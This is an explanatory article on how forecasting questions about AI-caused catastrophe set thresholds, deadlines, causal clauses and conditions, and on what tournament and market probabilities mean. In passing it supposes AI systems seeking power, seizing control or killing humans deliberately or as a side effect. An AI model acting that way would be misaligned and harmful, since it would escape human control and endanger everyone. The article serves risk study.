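# How Forecasting Questions Define an AI-Caused Catastrophe

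## What is a forecasting question about AI catastrophe made of?

A forecasting question describes a possible future event and includes *resolution criteria*, the written rules that determine which facts make the question resolve Yes or No. People answer it with a probability. Forecasting websites and research groups have gathered many such answers about catastrophes that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause, but people often quote the percentages without the criteria, which differ between questions. One question counts only an event that leaves almost nobody alive, while another counts the death of a tenth of humanity. Some require that an AI system acted on its own, and others accept any disaster in which AI played a part. A forecaster could consistently answer 1% to one of these questions and 30% to another, so it makes sense to read the resolution criteria before the numbers.

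### Where the numbers come from

The website Metaculus collects probabilities from anyone who registers. Forecasters compete for accuracy scores, with no money at stake. The headline figure, the "community prediction", is the median, so half the forecasters gave a higher number and half a lower one.

For unlikely events the choice of a median matters a lot. On 11 August 2024 the user lbiii (2024) opened the question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* By January 2025, on Metaculus' page for the question, 44 people had answered, with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. If both are plain, unweighted figures, the more worried half of the group must have averaged at least 37%, and none of that shows in the headline. (The median later stood at 2%, with 76 forecasters.)

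Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana (Ṁ). Any user can write a question, and other users trade on it. A Yes share pays one mana if the question resolves Yes and nothing if it resolves No, so a trader who thinks an event is 20% likely has reason to buy at any price below 0.20. Buying Yes shares raises the price, selling them lowers it, and the current price serves as the group's probability. Traders who stake more mana move the price further, so their opinions count for more. On extinction questions, traders who correctly bet Yes would not be alive to collect their winnings.

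The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead convenes panels of experts and skilled forecasters on long-term problems, including AI, according to *About FRI*. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) recounts how his tournaments identified the best human predictors, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. FRI pays its panellists and usually reports separate medians for experts and superforecasters.

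It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy when a question won't resolve until 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed reciprocal scoring as a substitute. The organisers randomly assign strong forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's forecasts, so feedback comes within days. The method works only if each team assumes that the other is trying to get the answer right, and Karger and his co-authors concede that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. FRI used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants.

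### The parts of one question

The question about 5,000 survivors is a good example because the study behind it is public. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used it as the "ultimate question" of an FRI project that asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what earlier events would change their minds about AI and extinction. The answer is Yes if the global population falls below 5,000 at any time before 2100 and AI is a proximate cause of the fall.

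The *threshold* is the least harm that counts. Here it is a population level rather than a number of deaths, which makes it very demanding. If a plague killed 99.99% of people, roughly 800,000 would still be alive and the answer would be No. The phrase "at any time" makes the threshold easier to meet, because the population only has to fall below 5,000 for a moment, even if it later recovers.

The *deadline* is the end of 2099. The Metaculus question closes on 1 January 2100 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 July, which leaves six months to check the outcome. The question would resolve No if an AI system seized power in 2095 but killed the last humans in 2101.

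The *causal clause* states how AI must be connected to the harm. The title uses only the verb "cause", which the study narrows to a proximate cause, one close enough to the harm to bear responsibility for it. The study defines that term with a but-for test that looks back one year from the event.

Neither the study's one-sentence version nor the longer note that expands it includes a *definition of AI*. Even for an event this large, that gap would matter if a war began with a fault in ordinary target-recognition software, because it would be unclear whether the software counted as AI. McCaslin and colleagues were stricter in other questions. One, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), lists AGI-like abilities, including skill at programming and at answering hard questions in diverse subjects. Another depends on whether, by 2030, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he is at least 90%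 confident that an AI exists that fits his own definition of an advanced, planning, strategically aware system. If he is unavailable, a panel of experts decides.

The *resolver* is whoever applies the criteria and declares the answer. On Metaculus this is the platform's staff, and on Manifold it is normally the user who wrote the question. Either arrangement may fail if the event leaves fewer than 5,000 people on Earth. Even if humanity survives, the resolver of a long-range question may die before it resolves. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of AI risk for us to assess in 2023?*, the author promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, superintelligences and other experts in 2100. When a trader asked what should happen if the author is dead by then, the author replied that whoever is in charge of resolution should run the same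 poll as faithfully as possible.

Questions about less severe disasters usually also need a *window*, the period within which the harm must occur. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked Metaculus users about a fall of that size during any five-year period. With about 8 billion people alive, that means a net loss of about 800 million. If the population shrank by 1% a year for three decades, it would fall by about a quarter, but the question would not resolve Yes because no five-year loss would exceed 5%. The specimen needs no window, because a fall to 5,000 counts however long it takes.

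Tamay's question also has no causal clause, which makes it an *all-cause question*. Nuclear war, pandemic, famine and AI all count. At one reading, the median of 398 forecasters was 35%.

### Conditional questions and annulment

Metaculus gets from Tamay's question to AI by means of a second one: if a global catastrophe occurs, will it be due to an AI failure-mode? This is a *conditional question*, which applies only if some other event happens first. Its median, shown on the site beside lbiii's question, was 27%. The two numbers combine by multiplication:

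P(AI-caused catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI-caused, given a catastrophe) = 0.35 × 0.27 ≈ 0.09

The second factor is the *attribution share*, the part of the total risk that forecasters assign to AI. Multiplying the medians of the two factors gives only a rough guide to what anyone believes, because the medians come from crowds of different sizes, probably at different times, and the product of two medians need not be the median of the products.

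If no catastrophe happens, Metaculus annuls the second question, and nobody gains or loses points. Manifold would resolve such a question N/A ("not applicable") and give traders their mana back. So the 27% forecast can be tested only if a tenth of humanity has died within five years.

Question writers can also choose to include an N/A outcome. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves N/A if humanity is extinct, and may also resolve N/A if data are lacking or civilisation has collapsed. Traders who expect extinction therefore have no stake in the prices, which apply only to futures in which humanity survives.

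FRI also uses conditional questions to compare which earlier events matter most to different forecasters. Its Metaculus series, *Conditional Trees* (2024), contains the near-extinction question, four questions about nearer-term indicators, and four *conditional pairs*. In each pair, people forecast near-extinction twice, first assuming that the indicator event happens and then assuming that it doesn't. When the indicator question resolves, Metaculus can annul the forecast whose assumption proved false. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* explains that a set of conditional questions allows this comparison when they all share one outcome.

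The answers should also be consistent with each other, but sometimes they are not. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market on the same fall below 5,000 people, has a price for each condition. The price of near-extinction is 45% if someone shuts down an AI system by 2050 for power-seeking behaviour, and 13% otherwise. It is 13% if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030, and 5% otherwise. The overall probability has to lie between the two prices in each pair, because it is their average, weighted by how likely the condition is. It must therefore be at least 13% according to the shutdown pair and at most 13% according to the revenue pair. Both can hold only if traders are close to certain that revenue will keep doubling and that no such shutdown will occur. More likely, the prices are inconsistent because the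 market had seen only about Ṁ230 of trading, apparently from two people.

### Strict questions and important ones

A threshold, a deadline and a causal clause make a question easier to settle, but each excludes some of what people worry about. Karger and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Their main concern is time. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, too late for the answers to be useful, while questions that resolve soon may have little bearing on extinction. They recommend a mix of strict questions whose relevance is uncertain and clearly relevant questions that are hard to settle.

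To choose the strict ones, they suggest checking how much an early event would change forecasts of a later one. In an invented example, forecasters give a 45% chance that annual world economic growth will exceed 15% by 2045 if AI does well on a programming benchmark by 2030, and a 10% chance if it does not. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series is also easy to verify, but forecasters put the chance of such growth at 15% either way, so only the benchmark is worth asking about.

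Turning a worry into a strict question takes a lot of drafting. The experts whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed suggested prompts that could not be resolved as written. A team of writers then drafted several versions of each and checked for cases where the wording would produce a false Yes or a false No. The fear that automated administration might strip people of their rights became a question with five numerical tests. It resolves Yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population or 0.5% of GDP for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or meet one of three similar conditions on movement, internet access, and housing or jobs. The writers also adjusted thresholds when a question looked too certain to go one way, because forecasters learn little from such a question. Some thresholds were therefore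 set partly to make the question informative, and they do not mark the point at which the harm becomes serious.

The study measures informativeness as *value of information* (VOI). Write U for AI-caused extinction by 2100 and c for the indicator event. Then

VOI = P(c) × D[P(U given c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U given not c), P(U)]

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Dividing by the largest value possible for that forecaster gives the share of the uncertainty about U that the indicator would remove, on average. Suppose that someone puts extinction at 2%, gives the indicator a 10% chance, and would move to 11% if it happened and to 1% if it did not. The share comes to about 13%.

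Real indicators did worse. Among eight superforecasters, the best of the study's questions, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments responding badly, would have removed an average of 6.34% of their uncertainty. The best of ten popular questions from existing platforms would have removed 0.28%. Careful drafting clearly helped, but even the strict question they found most useful would have removed little of their uncertainty, and it was itself about mass death. The sample is also small, and the figures rest on the forecasters' own guesses about how they would change their minds.

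Results on strict questions also don't yet show whose long-range forecasts are more trustworthy. Superforecasters and domain experts had disagreed widely about extinction from AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) goes further, arguing that the clear-cut parameters of tournament questions do not represent the messiness of real situations. That is fair, but looser wording would not solve the problem, because forecasters would fill the gaps in different ways. This can happen even when a strict definition exists. In their model interview script, McCaslin and colleagues recommend having an exact definition of the ultimate outcome ready in case a participant asks for one. But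 they also say interviewers can tell people to interpret the outcome in a common-sense way, since forecasting it is not the goal of the exercise. The experts in their study gave AI-caused extinction an average probability of 17%, and some of them may have been thinking of a different event from the one in the footnote.

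## How many deaths make a catastrophe?

Thresholds in current questions range from 50 deaths to the death of all 8 billion people. The world would soon recover from some disasters that meet a low threshold, while a high threshold excludes disasters that would kill hundreds of millions.

### From 50 deaths to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses one of the lowest thresholds, asking whether an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages before the end of 2050. A single airliner crash could meet that threshold. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, and in January 2025 the median forecast from 135 people was 75%. For a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, the median on Metaculus was 25%, though only 36 people had answered.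 Accidents of this size are common enough for people to reason from experience, but a Yes would not show whether 50 people had died or 50 million.

A threshold of one million deaths limits a question to events on the scale of a large war or pandemic, which are rare but have a usable historical record. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used that record to estimate the chance of a natural pandemic this deadly within ten years. They counted four in the past century: COVID-19, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the influenza pandemic of 1957–1958. If the chance is 4% every year, the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. The forecasters' own estimates ranged from 10% to 30%, with an aggregate of 22%. AI has no such record, but a forecaster can at least ask whether it is likely to be more or less deadly than influenza. The threshold would exclude the Rwandan genocide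 of 1994, which killed about 800,000 people in 100 days.

The next common threshold is the death of 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. Nothing in modern history comes close to that share. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the people then alive. The threshold excludes familiar kinds of disaster, but an AI system could also kill 700 million people and the question would still resolve No.

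In a follow-up question, Metaculus asks forecasters to assume that an AI catastrophe of this size has happened and estimate the probability that it will reduce the human population by at least 95%. In early 2025 the median forecast was 50%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 15% to 87.5%. A 95% loss would still leave about 400 million people, more than the population of the United States, so the question covers catastrophes that ruin most societies but do not necessarily end the species.

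For extinction, question writers often use a threshold of 5,000 survivors. In one review of published estimates across many species, the median minimum viable population was 4,169, so a human population under 5,000 might be too small to last. The threshold is also more practical than strict extinction, under which one family surviving in a bunker would change the answer from Yes to No. FRI's 2022 tournament counted either extinction or a fall in population below 5,000. Its follow-up survey used the term "human extinction" without defining it.

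### The same forecasters at two thresholds

Two published forecasts usually differ in both the threshold and the people who answered. In FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same participants forecast both 10% of people dying because of AI and the human population falling below 5,000, so the effect of the threshold can be separated from the effect of who answered.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Rose Hadshar's summary, written with FRI, swaps these two numbers, but the table in the same post has forecasts from 88 superforecasters.) Over four stages, participants argued with teammates and revised their forecasts and reasons. Each team wrote up its main arguments for higher and lower numbers, and FRI rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good rationales. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

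The medians are for 2100. Rows without a named group are from superforecasters, and the two pathogen rows come from the survey after the tournament.

| Cause | More than 10% of humans die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (superforecasters) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| AI (AI experts) | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
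| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 556 |

For AI, the two outcomes are nested events, meaning that the milder one includes the more severe one. A population that never lost more than 10% in five years would need almost 700 years to shrink from 8 billion to 5,000, so any such fall by 2100 must include a 10% die-off on the way. Dividing the smaller figure by the larger therefore gives a rough chance that a catastrophe, once it happens, leaves almost nobody alive. It comes to 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. (Only roughly, because these are ratios of medians, and only about 30 AI experts answered.)

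Raising the threshold from 10% to near-extinction divides the superforecasters' probability by 5.6. At the 10% threshold, the AI experts' probability is also 5.6 times the superforecasters'. The experts give near-extinction a 3% probability, which is higher than the 2% that superforecasters give the 10% threshold. Without their thresholds, these two figures would make the groups appear to nearly agree.

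The threshold also changes which danger looks worse. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill 10% of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. A RAND scientist gives the physical reason in Scientific American: even if an AI launched all 12,000 or so warheads, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.

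Many of the tournament's teams thought that the same difficulty would limit AI. Hadshar reports that one team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people live in uncontacted groups that need nothing from the wider world. Another compared remote villagers to raccoons, which pose too little threat for a hostile AI to bother hunting them down. These arguments assume that an AI would kill people because they are rivals, and would stop once the rivals were gone. Other participants imagined deaths as a side effect. For example, an AI might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would kill people even on remote islands. How far the forecast should drop between the two thresholds depends largely on which of these scenarios is more plausible.

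The median forecast dropped much further among the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts. In the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, it fell from 1.82% to 0.088%, a factor of about 21. In the top fifth of AI experts, just five people, it fell from 3% to 0.24%, a factor of 12.5. If people who predict their colleagues well also predict the world well, the threshold matters even more than the main table suggests. But there is reason to doubt this, because superforecasters did better on this measure mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have often discussed forecasts with each other. The tournament's short-range record doesn't settle the matter either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

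In 2022, superforecasters were far less worried than AI experts about mass death, but in 2026 they were slightly more inclined to expect a serious accident or attack. The 2026 question used the threshold at the bottom of the range, 50 deaths or $100 billion, and comes from Wave 9 of FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that FRI repeats with new questions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. The panels and deadlines differ between the two years, but the results are consistent with the two groups disagreeing more about how bad AI disasters can get than about whether any will happen.

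The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the event would happen, assuming it did. Both groups gave a 50% chance that it would be by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would be by 2031. The causes they most often expected were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, with transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation ranked lower. Most of these could lead to a few hundred deaths or very large financial losses, which would not meet a 10% threshold.

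### What the word "or" adds

Many of the lower thresholds offer a second way to reach Yes, usually an amount of money. The probability of "A or B" is at least as high as the probability of either alone:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

One of the two conditions is often easier to meet than the other. Dividing the dollar figure by the number of deaths gives an implied price per death, which helps show which is easier. If the two are equally hard to meet, the second may add little.

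Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* explicitly counts each death as $10 million of damage and adds it to other losses, so an accident that kills 50 people and destroys $500 million of property would qualify. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* treats a thousand deaths as equivalent to a billion dollars, or $1 million per death. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), defines a catastrophe as, for example, more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. These thresholds imply a value of $100,000 per death, the lowest of the three.

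| Question | Deaths | Dollar alternative | Implied price per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Manifold, Carlini question | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, lower bar | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, higher bar | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
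| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The first and last rows use the same dollar figure, but their death tolls differ by a factor of 20,000. In the LEAP question, 50 deaths will probably occur long before $100 billion in damages, so the dollar threshold adds little. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, however, a purely financial disaster would meet the definition long before AI had killed a million people.

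That survey was a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Saeri and his co-authors recruited 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of the 24 AI risks they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Each level had descriptions for ten kinds of harm. The catastrophic level included a "total surveillance state" and "authoritarian lock-in" as well as deaths and financial losses. Meeting any one description could be enough to qualify.

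The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies add no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. False or misleading information got 12.8%. That would be surprising as a forecast of a million deaths, but it makes more sense if many experts were thinking of lost money or a collapse of public trust.

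Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They first set the catastrophic level of financial loss at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion when a pilot test showed that some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. The level below still ends at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. They also concede that the descriptions may not be equally severe, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. When they compare their results with FRI's tournament, where forecasts for 2030 were 0.35% or lower, they note that their own definition was more lenient, with a threshold of one million deaths instead of 800 million. Counting harms other than death probably widens the gap further.

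Press coverage can easily drop the "or" from the definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by putting the odds at one in five that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions", and gives the full definition only later. The experts had put the chance of at least one kind of catastrophic harm at about one in five, not the chance of millions of deaths specifically. Nobody asked them how much of that probability came from deaths.

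Dollar thresholds also need a rule about financial markets. In January 2025 the success of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wiped roughly $1 trillion off the value of technology shares, but nobody was hurt and no system malfunctioned. One Manifold question, on whether an AI-related disaster will kill a million people or cause $1 trillion of damage before 2070, does not explicitly exclude such a fall, though its author presumably meant more direct damage. Manifold's text for the $1 billion question generally excludes stock-market swings, including a fall in a company's shares after its chatbot produces an embarrassing reply, and a brief crash like the one in May 2010.

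Even without market losses, $1 billion is not much damage for an accident in widely used software. A trader commenting on the same Manifold question suggested that the answer might already be Yes if a chatbot had written the bug behind the CrowdStrike outage, which disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024. With a threshold this low, forecasters have to consider ordinary programming errors as much as dangerous AI. That may be one reason the market probability of an incident by the end of 2030 was 71% in Manifold's October 2025 figures.

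Rules for adding up deaths have a similar effect. The $1 billion question allows only a single event. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* requires one million deaths but combines separate incidents, even from different AI systems, if they fall within 365 days. Another Manifold market, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths, counts deaths that a fleet of self-driving cars causes over several years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers, so it could resolve Yes because of a technology that saved lives overall.

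### Does the probability fall smoothly?

If forecasters answered the same question at many thresholds, their answers would form a curve showing how probability changes from small accidents to extinction. A Manifold user, scrooge mcduck, created two sets of markets to estimate this curve, partly because traders who bet on extinction cannot collect if they are right. Plagues, wars and financial crashes roughly follow a *power law*, in which the chance of a disaster falls by a constant factor each time its size grows tenfold. The user proposes this as the starting assumption for AI too, but grants that the curve may be "spikier" than usual.

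Others think AI might kill a few people in car accidents and then, some years later, everyone at once, with little in between. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, commented that in most cases where this happens, nobody survives. Someone who held that view firmly would give almost the same answer to the tournament's two questions, but the median forecasts fell by a factor of four or more between them. Some LEAP panellists thought smaller disasters might frighten governments into acting before a larger one could happen, which is another reason to expect a drop.

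The prices for 2040 do at least fall in the right order. In April 2025, Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* listed these:

| Deaths, at least | Price |
|---|---|
| 100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 29% |
| 1 million | 25% |
| 10 million | 18% |
| 100 million | 16% |
| 1 billion | 7% |

On average, each tenfold increase in the death threshold lowers the market price by only 29%. In the tournament, raising the threshold about tenfold, from 800 million deaths to nearly 8 billion, lowered forecasts by 75% among AI experts and 82% among superforecasters. But the market for 10 million deaths had only nine traders, so the pattern in market prices may reflect the views of very few people.

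In early 2025, the earlier set of markets, with a deadline of 2029, put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths at 55% and of at least 10,000 deaths at 56%. These prices are inconsistent, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. They also leave no chance of a disaster that kills between 1,000 and 10,000 people, although the 2040 prices imply a 24% chance of one.

In a busy market, somebody would profit from the mistake and correct it. A trader could buy Yes on 1,000 deaths for Ṁ0.55 and No on 10,000 deaths for Ṁ0.44. The pair costs Ṁ0.99 and pays Ṁ2 if the toll falls between the two thresholds, and Ṁ1 otherwise. But a guaranteed gain of Ṁ0.01, perhaps years away, is hardly worth the trouble, and in a small market the purchases would soon move the prices. Most of these markets had fewer than 15 traders, and the one for 100,000 deaths had the most, with 28.

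Trading this thin can leave errors much larger than the one-point inversion. The price of 10,000 deaths before 2029 was 56%, 20 points above the April price of the same toll before 2040, even though any deaths before 2029 would also count toward the later deadline. Unless opinion shifted sharply between the two readings, at least one of those prices was wrong by ten points or more.

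## How do deadlines and time windows change the forecast?

A question with a later deadline covers every disaster that an earlier deadline would, so its probability should be at least as high. How much higher depends on how quickly forecasters think the risk builds up. A question can have up to three time limits, so it helps to check which ones apply before comparing two forecasts.

Besides a deadline and a window, some questions have a look-back limit, which sets how recently an AI system must have been involved. For example, McCaslin and colleagues put a one-year limit on their but-for test.

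Suppose a question sets three time limits: AI must kill 10% of humanity within five years, by the end of 2100, and must have contributed no more than a year before the disaster. In 2096 an AI system designs a virus. Terrorists release it in 2099, and it kills 7% of humanity by the end of 2100 and another 7% in 2101. The deaths fit within five years, but only 7% of humanity dies by the deadline, so the answer is No. The answer would still be No with a deadline of 2110, because the AI system designed the virus three years before the first death, which exceeds the one-year limit.

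### Converting forecasts to a yearly risk

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the probability of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, using three deadlines. Hadshar reports that the AI experts' medians were 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%.

Dividing each probability by the number of years works tolerably for small numbers but badly for large ones, because each year's risk applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. The standard solution is a *hazard rate*, which Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines as the chance of a catastrophe in a given month, provided that none has occurred before. Adding up the monthly hazards gives a total, H, and the probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is

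P = 1 − e^(−H)

In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. Running the formula backwards gives H = −ln(1 − P). For two deadlines T₁ and T₂, with probabilities P₁ and P₂, the average yearly risk between them is therefore

yearly risk = ln[(1 − P₁) / (1 − P₂)] / (T₂ − T₁)

The AI experts' forecasts imply an average hazard rate of ln(0.9965 / 0.95) / 20, or about 0.24% a year, between 2030 and 2050. The first period runs from the close of forecasting on 31 October 2022 to the end of 2030, about 8.2 years, and its starting probability, P₁, is zero.

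| Period | AI experts, per year | Superforecasters, per year | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to 2030 | 0.043% | 0.0012% | 35 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.24% | 0.036% | 6.6 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.15% | 0.028% | 5.4 |

The yearly risk changes over time. For the AI experts, it rises more than fivefold after 2030 and then falls by about a third, while for the superforecasters it rises about thirtyfold and then falls by a fifth. The two groups disagree far more, in relative terms, about the 2020s than about the rest of the century.

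For these forecasts, spreading the probability for 2100 evenly across the years gives a fairly safe estimate for a distant deadline such as 2050, but far too high an estimate for a near one such as 2030. The AI experts' 12% by 2100 averages 0.16% a year, which would give 1.3% by 2030, nearly four times their actual answer. The same method gives 0.22% by 2030 for superforecasters, more than twenty times their answer. By 2050, it gives 4.5% for the experts and 0.77% for the superforecasters, close to both groups' actual answers.

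With that caution, the formula can show how much of a disagreement comes from dates. Hadshar warns against directly comparing the tournament's forecasts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, partly because Ord's estimate runs to 2120. Spread evenly over the century from 2020, Ord's figure is about 0.105% a year, or 7.9% from the close of the tournament to 2100. The AI experts put the chance of near-extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Matching the dates removes only about two points of the gap, so the rest must come from real disagreement or from Ord's broader definition, which covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

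Another group of forecasters expects the danger much sooner. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) asks when the last human would die in that case. When 66 forecasters had answered, a quarter of the probability fell before late 2032, a quarter in the next 13 years, a quarter in the 55 years after that, and the rest over the final two centuries. These probabilities assume extinction, so they don't measure how likely it is. But a large share of the risk falls in years that the tournament's participants considered nearly safe.

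The tournament's forecasts about pathogens also imply a yearly risk that rises and then falls, more sharply than for AI. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) also converts these forecasts into yearly risks, to judge whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers. Domain experts' median probability that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years was 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. Using the formula above, the yearly risk is 0.15% up to 2030, 0.36% from 2030 to 2050, and only 0.05% afterwards. Perhaps the experts expected defences to catch up, a possibility that Clancy takes seriously.

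Or perhaps the drop comes from the medians, because the median forecast at each date may belong to a different person. Imagine three forecasters:

- Ana says 1% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.
- Ben says 5% and 6%.
- Chloe says 9% and 10%.

The median forecasts are 5%, from Ben, and 10%, from Chloe. Together these imply a risk of 0.11% a year after 2050. But Ana's own forecasts imply 0.43%, and Ben's and Chloe's about 0.02% each, so 0.11% matches nobody's view and is about five times the median. It would be better to convert each person's forecasts to a yearly risk before taking the median. The tournament had so few AI experts that their yearly figures could easily contain this kind of error.

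### Losses too slow for a five-year window

Tamay's question resolves Yes only if the world's population falls by at least 10% within five years. If the population shrank by 1.5% a year for 20 years, it would fall from 8 billion to 5.9 billion, a loss of 26%, but by no more than 7.3% in any five-year period. The question would not resolve Yes in that case, but it would if the population fell by 10% in a single year and then recovered. A 10% loss in five years requires an average decline of 2.1% a year. A seven-year window would be just long enough to count the slower decline.

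The deadliest events on record may fail to qualify as catastrophes for the same reason. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the FRI study, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but took a few decades to do so. A 20% loss spread evenly over 20 years is only 5.4% in each five-year period.

The tournament's question on pathogens, as Clancy quotes it, is about deaths among "humans alive at the beginning of the period", so births don't affect the count. Tamay's question is about a decrease in the population, which births can offset. About 130 million people are born and about 60 million die each year, so the population normally grows by roughly 350 million in five years. If births continued at that rate, a disaster would have to kill about 1.15 billion people, or 14% of humanity, to reduce the population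 by 800 million.

The two methods can therefore give opposite answers about the same slow decline. With births at their current level, a population decline of 1.5% a year would require about 190 million more deaths than usual each year, or over 900 million in five years. If AI caused those extra deaths, a question about the deaths of 10% of the people alive at the start would resolve Yes, while one about a 10% fall in population would resolve No. If births had dropped by three-quarters, the same decline would require only about 450 million extra deaths in five years, and both questions would resolve No.

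Ordinary population decline is too slow to matter under either wording. Even if nobody had another child, normal deaths would reduce the population by only about 4% in five years. It would take several decades without births before old age pushed the yearly loss above 2.1%. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* seem to think nothing like that is likely, since they expect about 8 or 9 billion people to be alive in 2122. So the 35% forecast on Tamay's question is almost entirely about disasters.

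Birth rates matter if a question measures the population against a projection. One Manifold market, *Will climate change decimate humans before 2070?*, counts lower fertility as well as deaths and uses the United Nations' 2022 projections as its baseline. If the UN had projected 10 billion people and only 9 billion were alive, that could count as a 10% reduction, even if the population had grown and nobody had died early. An AI question with this wording might resolve Yes if people with AI companions had fewer children.

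### Deadlines that start when AGI arrives

A calendar deadline is poorly suited to a danger that depends on how capable AI becomes. Gan distinguishes *state hazard*, which builds up each month that a model of a given ability exists, from *step hazard*, which comes with each advance in ability, however long the advance takes. If a pause delayed the most dangerous advances from 2045 to 2055, the forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2050 would fall sharply, even if the advances were just as dangerous when they came.

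The risk could also be concentrated in a short period. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the transition from fully automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible loss of control. If the hazard is constant over those months, it is about 7.7% a month. A forecaster who believed this might still give a low probability for 2030, because the transition might not have started by then.

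Some questions measure their time window from the arrival of AGI. One example is the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). In October 2025, the median forecast was 2%, from 142 forecasters. The latest forecast, from October 2026, is 1%, from 168 forecasters.

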